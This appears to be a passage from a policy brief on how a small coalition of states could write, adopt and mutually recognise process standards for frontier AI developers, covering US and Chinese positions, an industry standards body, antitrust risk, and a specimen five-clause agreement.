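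### A group with and without Washington

Unlike the two states in the example, the members of the Seoul group have unequal power. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) observe that the most capable general-purpose models come mostly from the United States and China. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but by outside estimates neither company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law. If the United States stayed out of a group of allies, the remaining members would be regulating companies that are almost all based abroad.

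The United States would probably stay out of any group that wanted binding rules. Business Standard quotes President Trump as telling Asian and Pacific leaders on 19 November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation". Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes the word as "globalist", not "robust". The word makes some difference, because a president who opposes only globalist rules might still accept rules written by Americans. In September, he had already called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme" after the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a single set of global principles and standards.

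The United States objects to regulation, not to working in a small group. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partners, including India, on supply chains and the protection of sensitive technology, as Hindustan Times' *‘AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled'* reports. It is willing to lead a small group on security and trade, and it has accepted voluntary safety commitments from companies in the White House Accord. In 2024 the brief could reasonably treat the Seoul signatories as like-minded about AI standards, but the United States, the most important of them, no longer fits that description.

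Events in Britain also cast doubt on the group's high rating for expertise. The British institute learns about frontier models largely by testing them before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Anthropic didn't share Claude Mythos 5.1 with the institute, although the institute had examined OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

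Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in October that the institute had soon gained access to other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But The Indian Express quotes him as adding that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain has real expertise, though it depends partly on American permission.

Process standards depend less on this permission than testing standards do. An assessor checking whether reviewers saw the test results in time needs the company's records, not its model. But a foreign regulator can get those records from a company in California only with the company's consent or some power over its business.

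BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails* reports that at a meeting in Ottawa in June 2026, several AI policy specialists, whom it does not name, argued for a coalition of "middle powers" separate from both Washington and Beijing. One participant had heard from staff at American AI companies who wanted such countries to step in. Another thought nothing would happen if Canada's prime minister called for a pause in AI development, because Canada lacked the chips to back up the demand. The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were meanwhile asking for a coalition led by the United States.

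Middle powers also have few binding rules to pool. Schwab and colleagues examined the rules of 20 such jurisdictions, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Their paper sets out the policy analyst Anton Leicht's argument that these states should concentrate on how people deploy AI, since they can't constrain the American companies that develop it.

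Whether he is right depends on how easily a company can follow different rules in different markets. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full documentation only to European customers, which is cheap because the expensive part is building the model. Other researchers reply that the safety measures in the EU Code apply to the model itself, so building a separate version for each market would cost too much.

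A company can follow some process rules in only one market, for example by publishing a long risk report in Europe and a short one elsewhere. But it can't review a training run only for Europe, because there is only one training run. A group without the United States should therefore concentrate on rules about decisions, such as who must approve a training run and what evidence they need. If a company follows these rules for one market, people everywhere benefit.

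A developer could still avoid the rules by staying out of the group's markets or entering them late, and its only penalty would be the lost sales. A group without the EU probably wouldn't have enough customers for that loss to matter. The EU is also the only likely member that can already restrict a frontier model's market access for breaking such rules. A small group that includes the EU is worth trying. It would probably have some influence on American companies and very little on Chinese ones that don't sell in its markets.

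### Legitimacy, exclusion, fragmentation and trade law

A small group would be writing rules about dangers that affect everyone, as happened with the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. Eleven states from outside the Council helped to negotiate the convention, but none was in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the negotiating committee as observers only in 2025, after the text was final.

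The remedy is to choose members by the rules they will adopt rather than by their wealth or alliances. Schwab and colleagues found that Kenya and Nigeria were drafting some of the most demanding duties in their sample for AI providers, and that Brazil and Chile were legislating ahead of several G7 members. None of the four is in the Seoul group. Admitting such states would make the group more legitimate and, in the two-state example, would also raise the share of strict partners that every outsider faces. New members could accept the existing text when they join and then vote on revisions, to avoid years of renegotiation.

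China's objection is harder to answer. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, the state newspaper China Daily described a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". It added that a global framework without China "is not quite global", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. China Daily was criticising companies, but the same complaint would apply to a group of American allies.

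The group could reply that its text binds only its members and the companies that sell to them, and that China will get a vote if the text goes to ISO. This is only a partial answer, because by then companies would have built their procedures around the text and the members would resist changes. Showing China the drafts early would help, and it would reveal little because most of the text would be public anyway.

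Another common standard might also add to the confusion. Developers already deal with the EU Code, three American state laws, ISO's standards and the accord, which differ in substance. For instance, California's "critical safety incident" has no direct counterpart in EU law. With another standard, a company could have to file one more report about the same event.

A common standard reduces fragmentation only if it replaces some of its members' existing rules. Members should therefore agree to accept a company's compliance with the standard as compliance with their own matching rules, and to repeal the duplicates. If they only want to sign the standard and keep all their existing rules, they probably should not set one.

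The trade law objection is based on the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) summarises this agreement as requiring countries to use international standards instead of domestic ones, to prevent favouritism. If a small group made its own standard binding, an excluded country could argue that the members should have used ISO/IEC 42001.

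The group would have several defences. The agreement lets a country depart from an international standard that would be ineffective for a legitimate aim, such as national security or human safety. A standard that lets companies choose their own risk criteria is arguably ineffective against severe risks. The agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, which falls under other rules. These defences are untested for frontier AI. The group could lower the risk by applying the same duties to domestic and foreign developers and by letting any state join.

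The same agreement is a reason to submit the text to ISO fairly soon. Bucknall and colleagues note that Chinese actors have used it to justify imposing standards on foreign companies in China, after largely pushing those standards through the UN's telecommunications agency themselves. They regard such misuse as an exception, but if the group does not submit its text, someone else's may become the international standard.

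### Process rules that rivals can share

Bucknall and colleagues also asked which kinds of cooperation on AI safety are least risky between rivals such as the United States and China. They considered four dangers:

- the joint work could make AI more capable everywhere;
- it could help the rival more than oneself;
- it could expose secrets about sensitive technology;
- it could give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by planting a hidden flaw in shared software.

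They compared four areas of work. Shared infrastructure and joint evaluations looked harder, because computing resources can also train dangerous models and testing a model's knowledge of weapons involves weapons secrets. It looked easier to research ways to verify claims about AI systems and to write shared protocols and best practices, including safety frameworks and standards.

Protocols do well on all four dangers largely because they record what both sides already know. Neither side learns much that is secret or needs access to the other's models. The paper suggests work on safety frameworks, a common definition of an AI incident, and technical standards for protecting model weights. Countries have already cooperated on cryptographic standards through ISO while keeping their own systems secret. A think-tank under China's industry ministry has also published safety commitments that several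 leading Chinese developers signed.

This partly supports the brief's view that process standards suit talks with China. But Bucknall and colleagues assess only the risks of cooperating, not the benefits, and a text that leaves out everything either side wants to keep secret may require little of anyone. They also warn that states and companies use standards negotiations to advance their own interests, and that politics can make the result less scientific. A shared protocol on incidents could avoid most of these problems, but a shared limit on biological risk would be much harder, because agreeing on whether a model exceeds it could mean discussing classified tests.

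Recent diplomacy has gone in the same direction. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Before they met again in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Both are matters for a process standard. But Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely in the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked whether the text would define an "incident" and who would staff each end of the channel.

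A hotline is of little use if the governments have nothing to report. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that companies in the United States and China do not currently supply the information the channel would need. No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the accord sets no reporting deadlines. China has demanded safety tests and protection against loss of control, but it spreads oversight across several ministries and has no central body that specialises in AI safety.

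An incident reporting standard could therefore come before a larger agreement with China. A small group of states could write the definitions, the reporting form and the deadlines, and China could adopt them for its own companies without joining an agreement or accepting the group's limits on risk. The two sides would then at least mean the same thing by "incident" when they used the hotline.

### If the companies write the standard

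AI companies may write a standard before states do. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They would do so "without government oversight", according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, who in July called for a mostly industry-funded American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release.

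The companies first wanted federal oversight. A draft executive order on a joint public-private body stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. This account comes from *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of a report by The Information.

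The authority's planned work overlaps heavily with what a group of states would want to cover. It would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The working group hasn't decided whether the authority should run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's own testing centre. Lee and Hedlin put that centre's budget at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for the British institute.

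By the brief's three criteria, the authority looks rather like the Seoul group. It would be fast and have more expertise than any government, but its legitimacy would be weak. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he sees the dispute as being over who writes the rules, who takes part and whose interests the rules protect. Gomez runs a competitor, but some others in the industry also fear that the authority will make it harder for new companies to compete, especially those that release open models. Meta and many open-model developers aren't expected to be in the first round of assessments, although the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough.

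*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg have also criticised self-regulation by AI companies. The companies are copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates American brokers, but this model supports the critics. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees its rules. The proposed authority would have no such overseer, and nobody has said how it would enforce its standards. Without enforcement powers, it would resemble the chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme.

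A smaller problem is that the candidates for scientific adviser reportedly include Beth Barnes, who runs METR, an assessor. If appointed, she would have to stay out of any decision about certifying METR or its competitors. The companies hadn't yet approached everyone on their list of possible leaders.

### The antitrust suit

Competition law gives the companies another reason to want a government involved. On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) in a federal court in Northern California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

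The alleged agreement took place mostly in public. On 12 September Amodei published his essay calling for cooperation on a slowdown, and leaders of the other three companies expressed support the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior staff at several companies described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". These statements seem weak evidence of a binding deal, since rivals can agree with an essay without promising one another anything. But a lawsuit can make companies more cautious even if it fails.

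The plaintiffs object to replacing individual accountability with "collective restraint", according to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws': Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google face lawsuit over ‘illegal agreement’*. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself. They also don't oppose companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation, Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports.

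The suit isn't about the planned standards authority, and most process rules would be fairly safe from a similar claim. American courts generally treat a joint standard with a plausible public benefit more leniently than an agreement between rivals to produce less. Customers lose nothing if competitors all agree to keep an evaluation log, but a shared rule that nobody may use a new model for research for 60 days is much closer to an agreement to slow down. Unfortunately, the rules with the greatest legal risk, such as waiting periods and conditions for stopping a release, are often the ones that would do most for safety.

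Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption or a law to begin. His position is reasonable for logs, drills and incident forms. For anything that delays a product, it would be safer if the companies proposed the wording and governments decided on it and made it binding. The companies would still supply most of the expertise, as they do for FINRA's rules, but they would no longer be agreeing among themselves on how fast to compete.

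## How a small group could agree on a standard and apply it

A group of states that wants a common standard has to choose its members and first topics, write the text, adopt it at home, recognise each other's assessments, admit new members and submit the text to ISO. Governments have signed or proposed several joint texts on frontier AI since September 2026, but none yet contains rules detailed enough for an assessor to check a company against.

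### What governments have agreed so far

The table compares seven initiatives. The entry on the network of AI safety institutes comes from the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the one on Britain and Canada from The St Kitts Nevis Observer, and the one on the Carolina Principles from MeriTalk.

| Initiative | Who | What it commits anyone to do | Subject |
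|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten members, including the EU, Kenya and the United States | Nothing binding; members exchange evaluation methods and have written a first guide to best practice | Testing |
| UK and Canada partnership, October 2026 | Two states | Work together on interoperable standards, share information, hold regular technical exchanges | Process and testing |
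| Paris call, November 2026 | Six to nine states and about ten companies | Companies promise shutdown mechanisms and disclosure of known risks; governments promise safe channels for whistleblowers; all voluntary | Mostly process |
| Technology stability board | Canada's proposal | Nothing yet | Undecided |
| Australia's planned law | Australia | Nothing yet; developers would have six duties | Process, plus outside testing |
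| Manchester Compact | Britain's proposal to the G20 | Nothing yet | General principle |
| Carolina Principles, September 2026 | G20 members, who include China and the United States | Nothing binding; governments should use existing sector rules where appropriate | General principle |

Reports differ on who signed the Paris call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, and notes that the list is being updated. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out one company, Sakana AI. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that all three added states took part in the meeting, so either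 they signed late or the Dutch government counted participants as signatories. Global News also names Japan among the first to endorse the text. Six states therefore certainly signed, and the other three probably did. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary took part (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

Even the wording varies. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian text doesn't.

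The most useful part of the call for a group writing a standard is the promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities set or recognise. The promise means little while most signatory states have no such standard for frontier models. But if a group wrote one, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral would already have promised to follow it. Other passages are much weaker. Developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and the signatories only "recognize the value" of better incident reporting. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law and technology specialist at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

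Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). There was no sign of those details by 4 December, when The National reported that Burnham would outline his ideas at the meeting. The standards may be mainly technical. The institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, called for new technical practices and controls that could later inform formal standards, and said the institute was not trying to impose requirements on developers.

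The Carolina Principles may leave room for a frontier AI standard. G20 ministers agreed to apply existing sector rules where appropriate, and to focus new regulation on what those rules can't address. That exception could cover frontier AI, because a banking or medical regulator has no reason to review the training of a general-purpose model. A new international body would meet more resistance. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Washington would press G20 members not to create new bodies to oversee AI.

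### Choosing members

The group could start from an existing list of states. The institute network has the technical staff, but its members include the United States, which opposes binding rules. The Paris signatories have already agreed on a text with some of the main developers. But the EU itself did not sign, and under the AI Act the European Commission, not France or the Netherlands, has the power to restrict a frontier model.

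An American-led group would have the most power over developers. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for one in June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026). But for now, such a group would probably produce only voluntary standards.

Commitments would be a better basis for choosing members. Each founding member could promise to apply the standard through law or government purchasing within, say, 18 months. A plausible core is the EU, Australia, Canada, Japan and the UK. The EU has enforcement powers, Australia plans to legislate, and the UK has an experienced testing institute.

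Britain's commitment is the most doubtful. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. It hopes to get that agreement at the Manchester summit on 27–28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. A British AI law might therefore not take effect until 2028 or later. If every state waited for the others, none would have reason to expect strict rules from its partners.

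### Choosing the first topics

The group could start with limits on severe risks, because these would do the most for safety. But members would have to agree on how much danger is acceptable, which could take years.

Incident reporting is a better first topic because it appears in the Paris call, Australia's plan and the Manchester Compact, and depends little on shared values. The need is also large. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries' readiness to govern frontier AI and found that fewer than 30%, or at most seven, had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

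Experts from Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei contributed to that report, which also recommends joint incident reporting. It doesn't represent the Chinese government's position, but it suggests that a good reporting form might be used in China.

The group could add a few other rules that developers already follow somewhere, such as publishing a safety framework and reviewing a model before extensive internal use. It should leave numerical limits for the second version of the standard, but set a date for that version in the first. Otherwise the group may only ever cover the easy topics.

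### Drafting the text

**Safety institutes** could draft a standard fastest, because their staff test frontier models and know what developers can do. But their network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has moved away from such work and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its first joint guide covers how to evaluate models. Rules on who may approve a release are a different subject, and the American member would probably object to them. The founding states' institutes would therefore have to write the standard outside the network.

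A standards body knows how to write requirements that an auditor can check, and it has established procedures for handling objections. Using one would also make the text easier to submit to ISO later, but a formal project can take three years.

A new board could keep the standard up to date and check whether governments apply it. Canada's proposed technology stability board would be modelled on the Financial Stability Board, an international group that monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. But on 3 December, Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent* that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, did not confirm that the board will be set up.

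Likely members also disagree about institutions. In September, Canada and about 20 other states called on UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). France did not sign (Le Monde Informatique, *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*), though it hosted the Paris meeting seven weeks later.

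The founding states' institutes should start writing the text without waiting for a board, and could finish in about nine months. A few people from a standards body could help make the requirements precise. Companies and the public should be able to comment on a full draft. For the parts the EU Code doesn't settle, drafters can use *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) to see which rules most companies already accept. It compares the policies of 12 developers and refers to the EU Code and SB 53.

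### Adopting it at home

Once ministers have signed the text, each state has to make it binding on companies. A law that refers to one fixed version of the standard goes out of date quickly. The law could instead refer to whichever version is current, but that would let officials from other countries change domestic law, which many parliaments won't accept. As a compromise, each new version could take effect after 90 days unless the national parliament rejects it.

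Australia has the best opportunity to do this. Piper Alderman lists the six duties that its planned law would place on frontier developers:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as technology changes.

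A new regulator would enforce these duties, with technical help from Australia's AI Safety Institute. But the government hasn't said which companies the law will cover, what counts as an incident or as "rapidly", how large the penalties will be or when the law will take effect. If the group agreed on definitions and deadlines soon, Australia could write them into its law. Otherwise Australia will choose its own, and the other members will have one more national regime to reconcile.

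Members without an AI law could apply the standard through other legislation. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious cyberattacks on essential services within 24 hours, and the government might be able to add a duty on AI developers to it. A state can also write the standard into its own contracts.

### Reaching developers based abroad

Members could try to influence companies outside their own territory in four ways.

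Members can refuse to let a developer sell frontier models in their markets unless it follows the standard. This threat is more credible if they all adopt the same text. Suppose compliance costs a developer $50 million a year, and it earns $30 million a year in each of five countries. If one country sets its own rules, the developer is better off leaving that market. If all five adopt the same rules, leaving would save it $50 million but lose it $150 million, so it will probably stay.

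The threat can fail if voters and businesses want the product enough to make the government back down, or if people get the model anyway, through a foreign account or a copy of published weights. The developer's home government can also interrupt the supply. In June 2026, an American directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A state that depends on such a model may hesitate to threaten its developer. A ban that applied only in member countries would also require a reliable way to check where users are.

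Governments can apply the standard through procurement, by buying only from developers that follow it. They can start quickly, often without a new law, and can attach the same condition to public investments, such as the $1.6 billion that Canada has announced for Cohere. But government contracts may be a small part of a developer's income, and a defence ministry that wants the best model will ask for an exemption. The contract also has to cover how the company develops its models. Otherwise, the supplier could keep good records for the product the government buys and none for its next model.

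**Access to testing.** A government institute can offer developers things they can't easily get elsewhere, such as classified knowledge about weapons. Burnham has offered the British institute's help to companies and other countries. Members could reserve this help for developers that follow the standard, but then the most careless developers would get the least testing. It would be safer to test any developer's models and give faster service to those that comply. A developer with strong testers of its own may not need this help. Washington has also already shown that it can ask American companies to hold models back from Britain.

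Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in 2023 that an international body should certify states rather than companies. It would check whether a state's laws and regulator meet a minimum standard. Other states could then refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified states, or refuse to export inputs such as advanced chips to those states. Belfield's chip proposal would apply similar certification to a narrower set of goods.

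One advantage of this approach is that the international body wouldn't have to see companies' secrets, because national regulators would inspect the companies. Another is that it would put pressure on governments that attract developers with lax rules. Civil aviation has a similar system, in which a UN agency audits how well states oversee airline safety.

But certification would fail if the members were unwilling to apply it to the United States. Refusing every product made with uncertified American AI would hurt them more than it would hurt the United States, so they would probably certify the country regardless or make an exception. Penalties would then fall only on weaker states. A government could also get certified by passing a good law that it never enforces. AI is also hard to trace through a supply chain, since an engineer may have used a chatbot to design one part of an imported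 car.

For the first few years, members should review each other's enforcement and publish the results, but should not impose import bans. Their main leverage should be access to the EU market, and members without a suitable law should use procurement.

### Recognising each other's assessments

Under mutual recognition, one state accepts another's assessment of a company or model as equal to its own. If nine states each assessed six developers every year, they would carry out 54 assessments a year, mostly of the same records. Mutual recognition would cut that to six, because one state would assess each developer for all nine.

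Relying on one assessor is risky. If each assessor has a 60% chance of finding a serious fault, one will miss it 40% of the time, and two working independently will both miss it 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4). Nine would almost never all miss it if they were independent, but in practice they would read the same documents and ask similar questions, so the last seven would add much less than independent assessors would. Two assessments per developer, or 12 in all, seem a reasonable compromise.

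A state can accept an assessment's findings of fact without accepting its verdicts on compliance and adequacy. Members should accept each other's findings of fact and compliance verdicts from the start. Each member should judge adequacy for itself until the group has agreed on limits for severe risks, because without them two honest regulators could reach different conclusions from the same facts.

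If a company could choose which state assesses it, it would choose the most lenient one. The group should therefore assign the two assessors and rotate them. A member that doubts an assessment should be able to suspend its recognition for 60 days by giving written reasons, while a third state checks the disputed part.

The partnership between Britain and Canada is the closest thing to a trial of this approach. The two governments will work on interoperable standards, which may differ in wording but are compatible enough for a company to reuse much of its evidence. Their stated aim is to "enable recognition and broad uptake" of suitable security practices, which falls short of accepting each other's assessments. They could go further by jointly assessing one developer and comparing their conclusions.

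They also plan to share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. France, Japan and the EU don't belong to it, so a wider group would need another secure channel. For less sensitive material, the Paris signatories have agreed to publish evaluation findings in a standard format, which would help states use each other's results.

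### Admitting new members and going to ISO

Existing members could vote on each applicant, or admit any state that meets published conditions. A vote lets them keep out a government they distrust, but makes the group look like a closed club. Published conditions are better, as long as the group checks within a year that the new member enforces the rules.

The conditions for joining shouldn't require a national testing laboratory. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that most of the 24 countries they studied had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. A state such as Kenya could join if it had a competent regulator, and use other members' assessments. The group could also let a state adopt only the incident rules, which might suit China or the United States.

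The G20 could help recruit members. The Manchester Compact has four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and AI is a force for good. The first three could be the headings of a process standard. If G20 leaders endorsed them, a small group could write the detailed rules and invite others to adopt them.

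A small group of states can begin without the United States and China. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs both on board, which is true of a global agreement. Britain may already have a smaller group in mind. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), citing a Politico report, describes Britain's plan as a "coalition of the willing" and says disagreements and a tight timetable are likely to make consensus very hard.

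The group could send its drafts to the ISO and IEC committee for comment from the beginning and formally submit the text to ISO about two years after adoption. The timing is a close call. A new text won't have much evidence behind it, and the committee might weaken it before anyone has learned whether it works. But a long delay would strengthen excluded states' objections. ISO's procedures have long allowed an existing standard to go to a vote without the usual early drafting stages, which would save time.

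The group would have to split the text before taking it to ISO, because ISO doesn't allow management system standards to set performance levels for products. The rules on responsibility, records, reviews and audits could go to ISO. Limits on what a model may do and tests of whether safeguards work could stay in a separate text that the group controls. Members should keep their own version in force until the ISO standard is at least as demanding.

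### A specimen first agreement

Ministers could sign the following clauses as a memorandum of understanding, which would be quicker than a treaty, and each member could then give them legal force through its own laws. Each clause is tied to an existing duty under EU or American state law. Most frontier developers that sell in the members' markets already have to prepare for these duties, so compliance should cost them fairly little. "Large developer" has the same meaning as in California's SB 53, though a member may cover smaller companies too.

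1. **Framework and responsibility.** Each member will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. It must state the company's risk criteria and name the officer who can stop a training run, an internal deployment or a release. *Existing duty:* signatories of the EU Code must have a framework and allocate responsibility for systemic risk. The named officer's power to stop is an addition.
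2. **Review before internal use.** Each member will require a written review, with reasons for the decision, before a large developer makes extensive internal use of a new frontier model. *Existing duty:* SB 53 requires a developer's framework to cover such reviews. This clause would also make the review itself compulsory.
3. **Incidents.** A large developer will notify a member within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that a serious incident has occurred. Unauthorised access by a model to an outside system counts as serious, including during a test. The member will staff its reporting channel day and night and inform any other affected member within 24 hours. *Existing duty:* New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline from 1 January 2027, but for a narrower range of incidents.
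4. **Report to the regulator.** By the time a new frontier model goes on sale in any member's market, its developer will give that member a full report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards. All members will accept the same document in the same format. *Existing duty:* signatories of the EU Code must send the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the EU market.
5. **Outside assessment.** Each large developer will undergo an independent assessment every year. Members will accept its findings of fact and its verdict on compliance, and each may still judge for itself whether the developer's safeguards are adequate. *Existing duty:* Illinois's SB 315 requires a yearly independent audit from 1 January 2028. Members could accept that audit as one of a developer's two assessments if the auditor also covers clauses 1 to 4 and gives them the full report.
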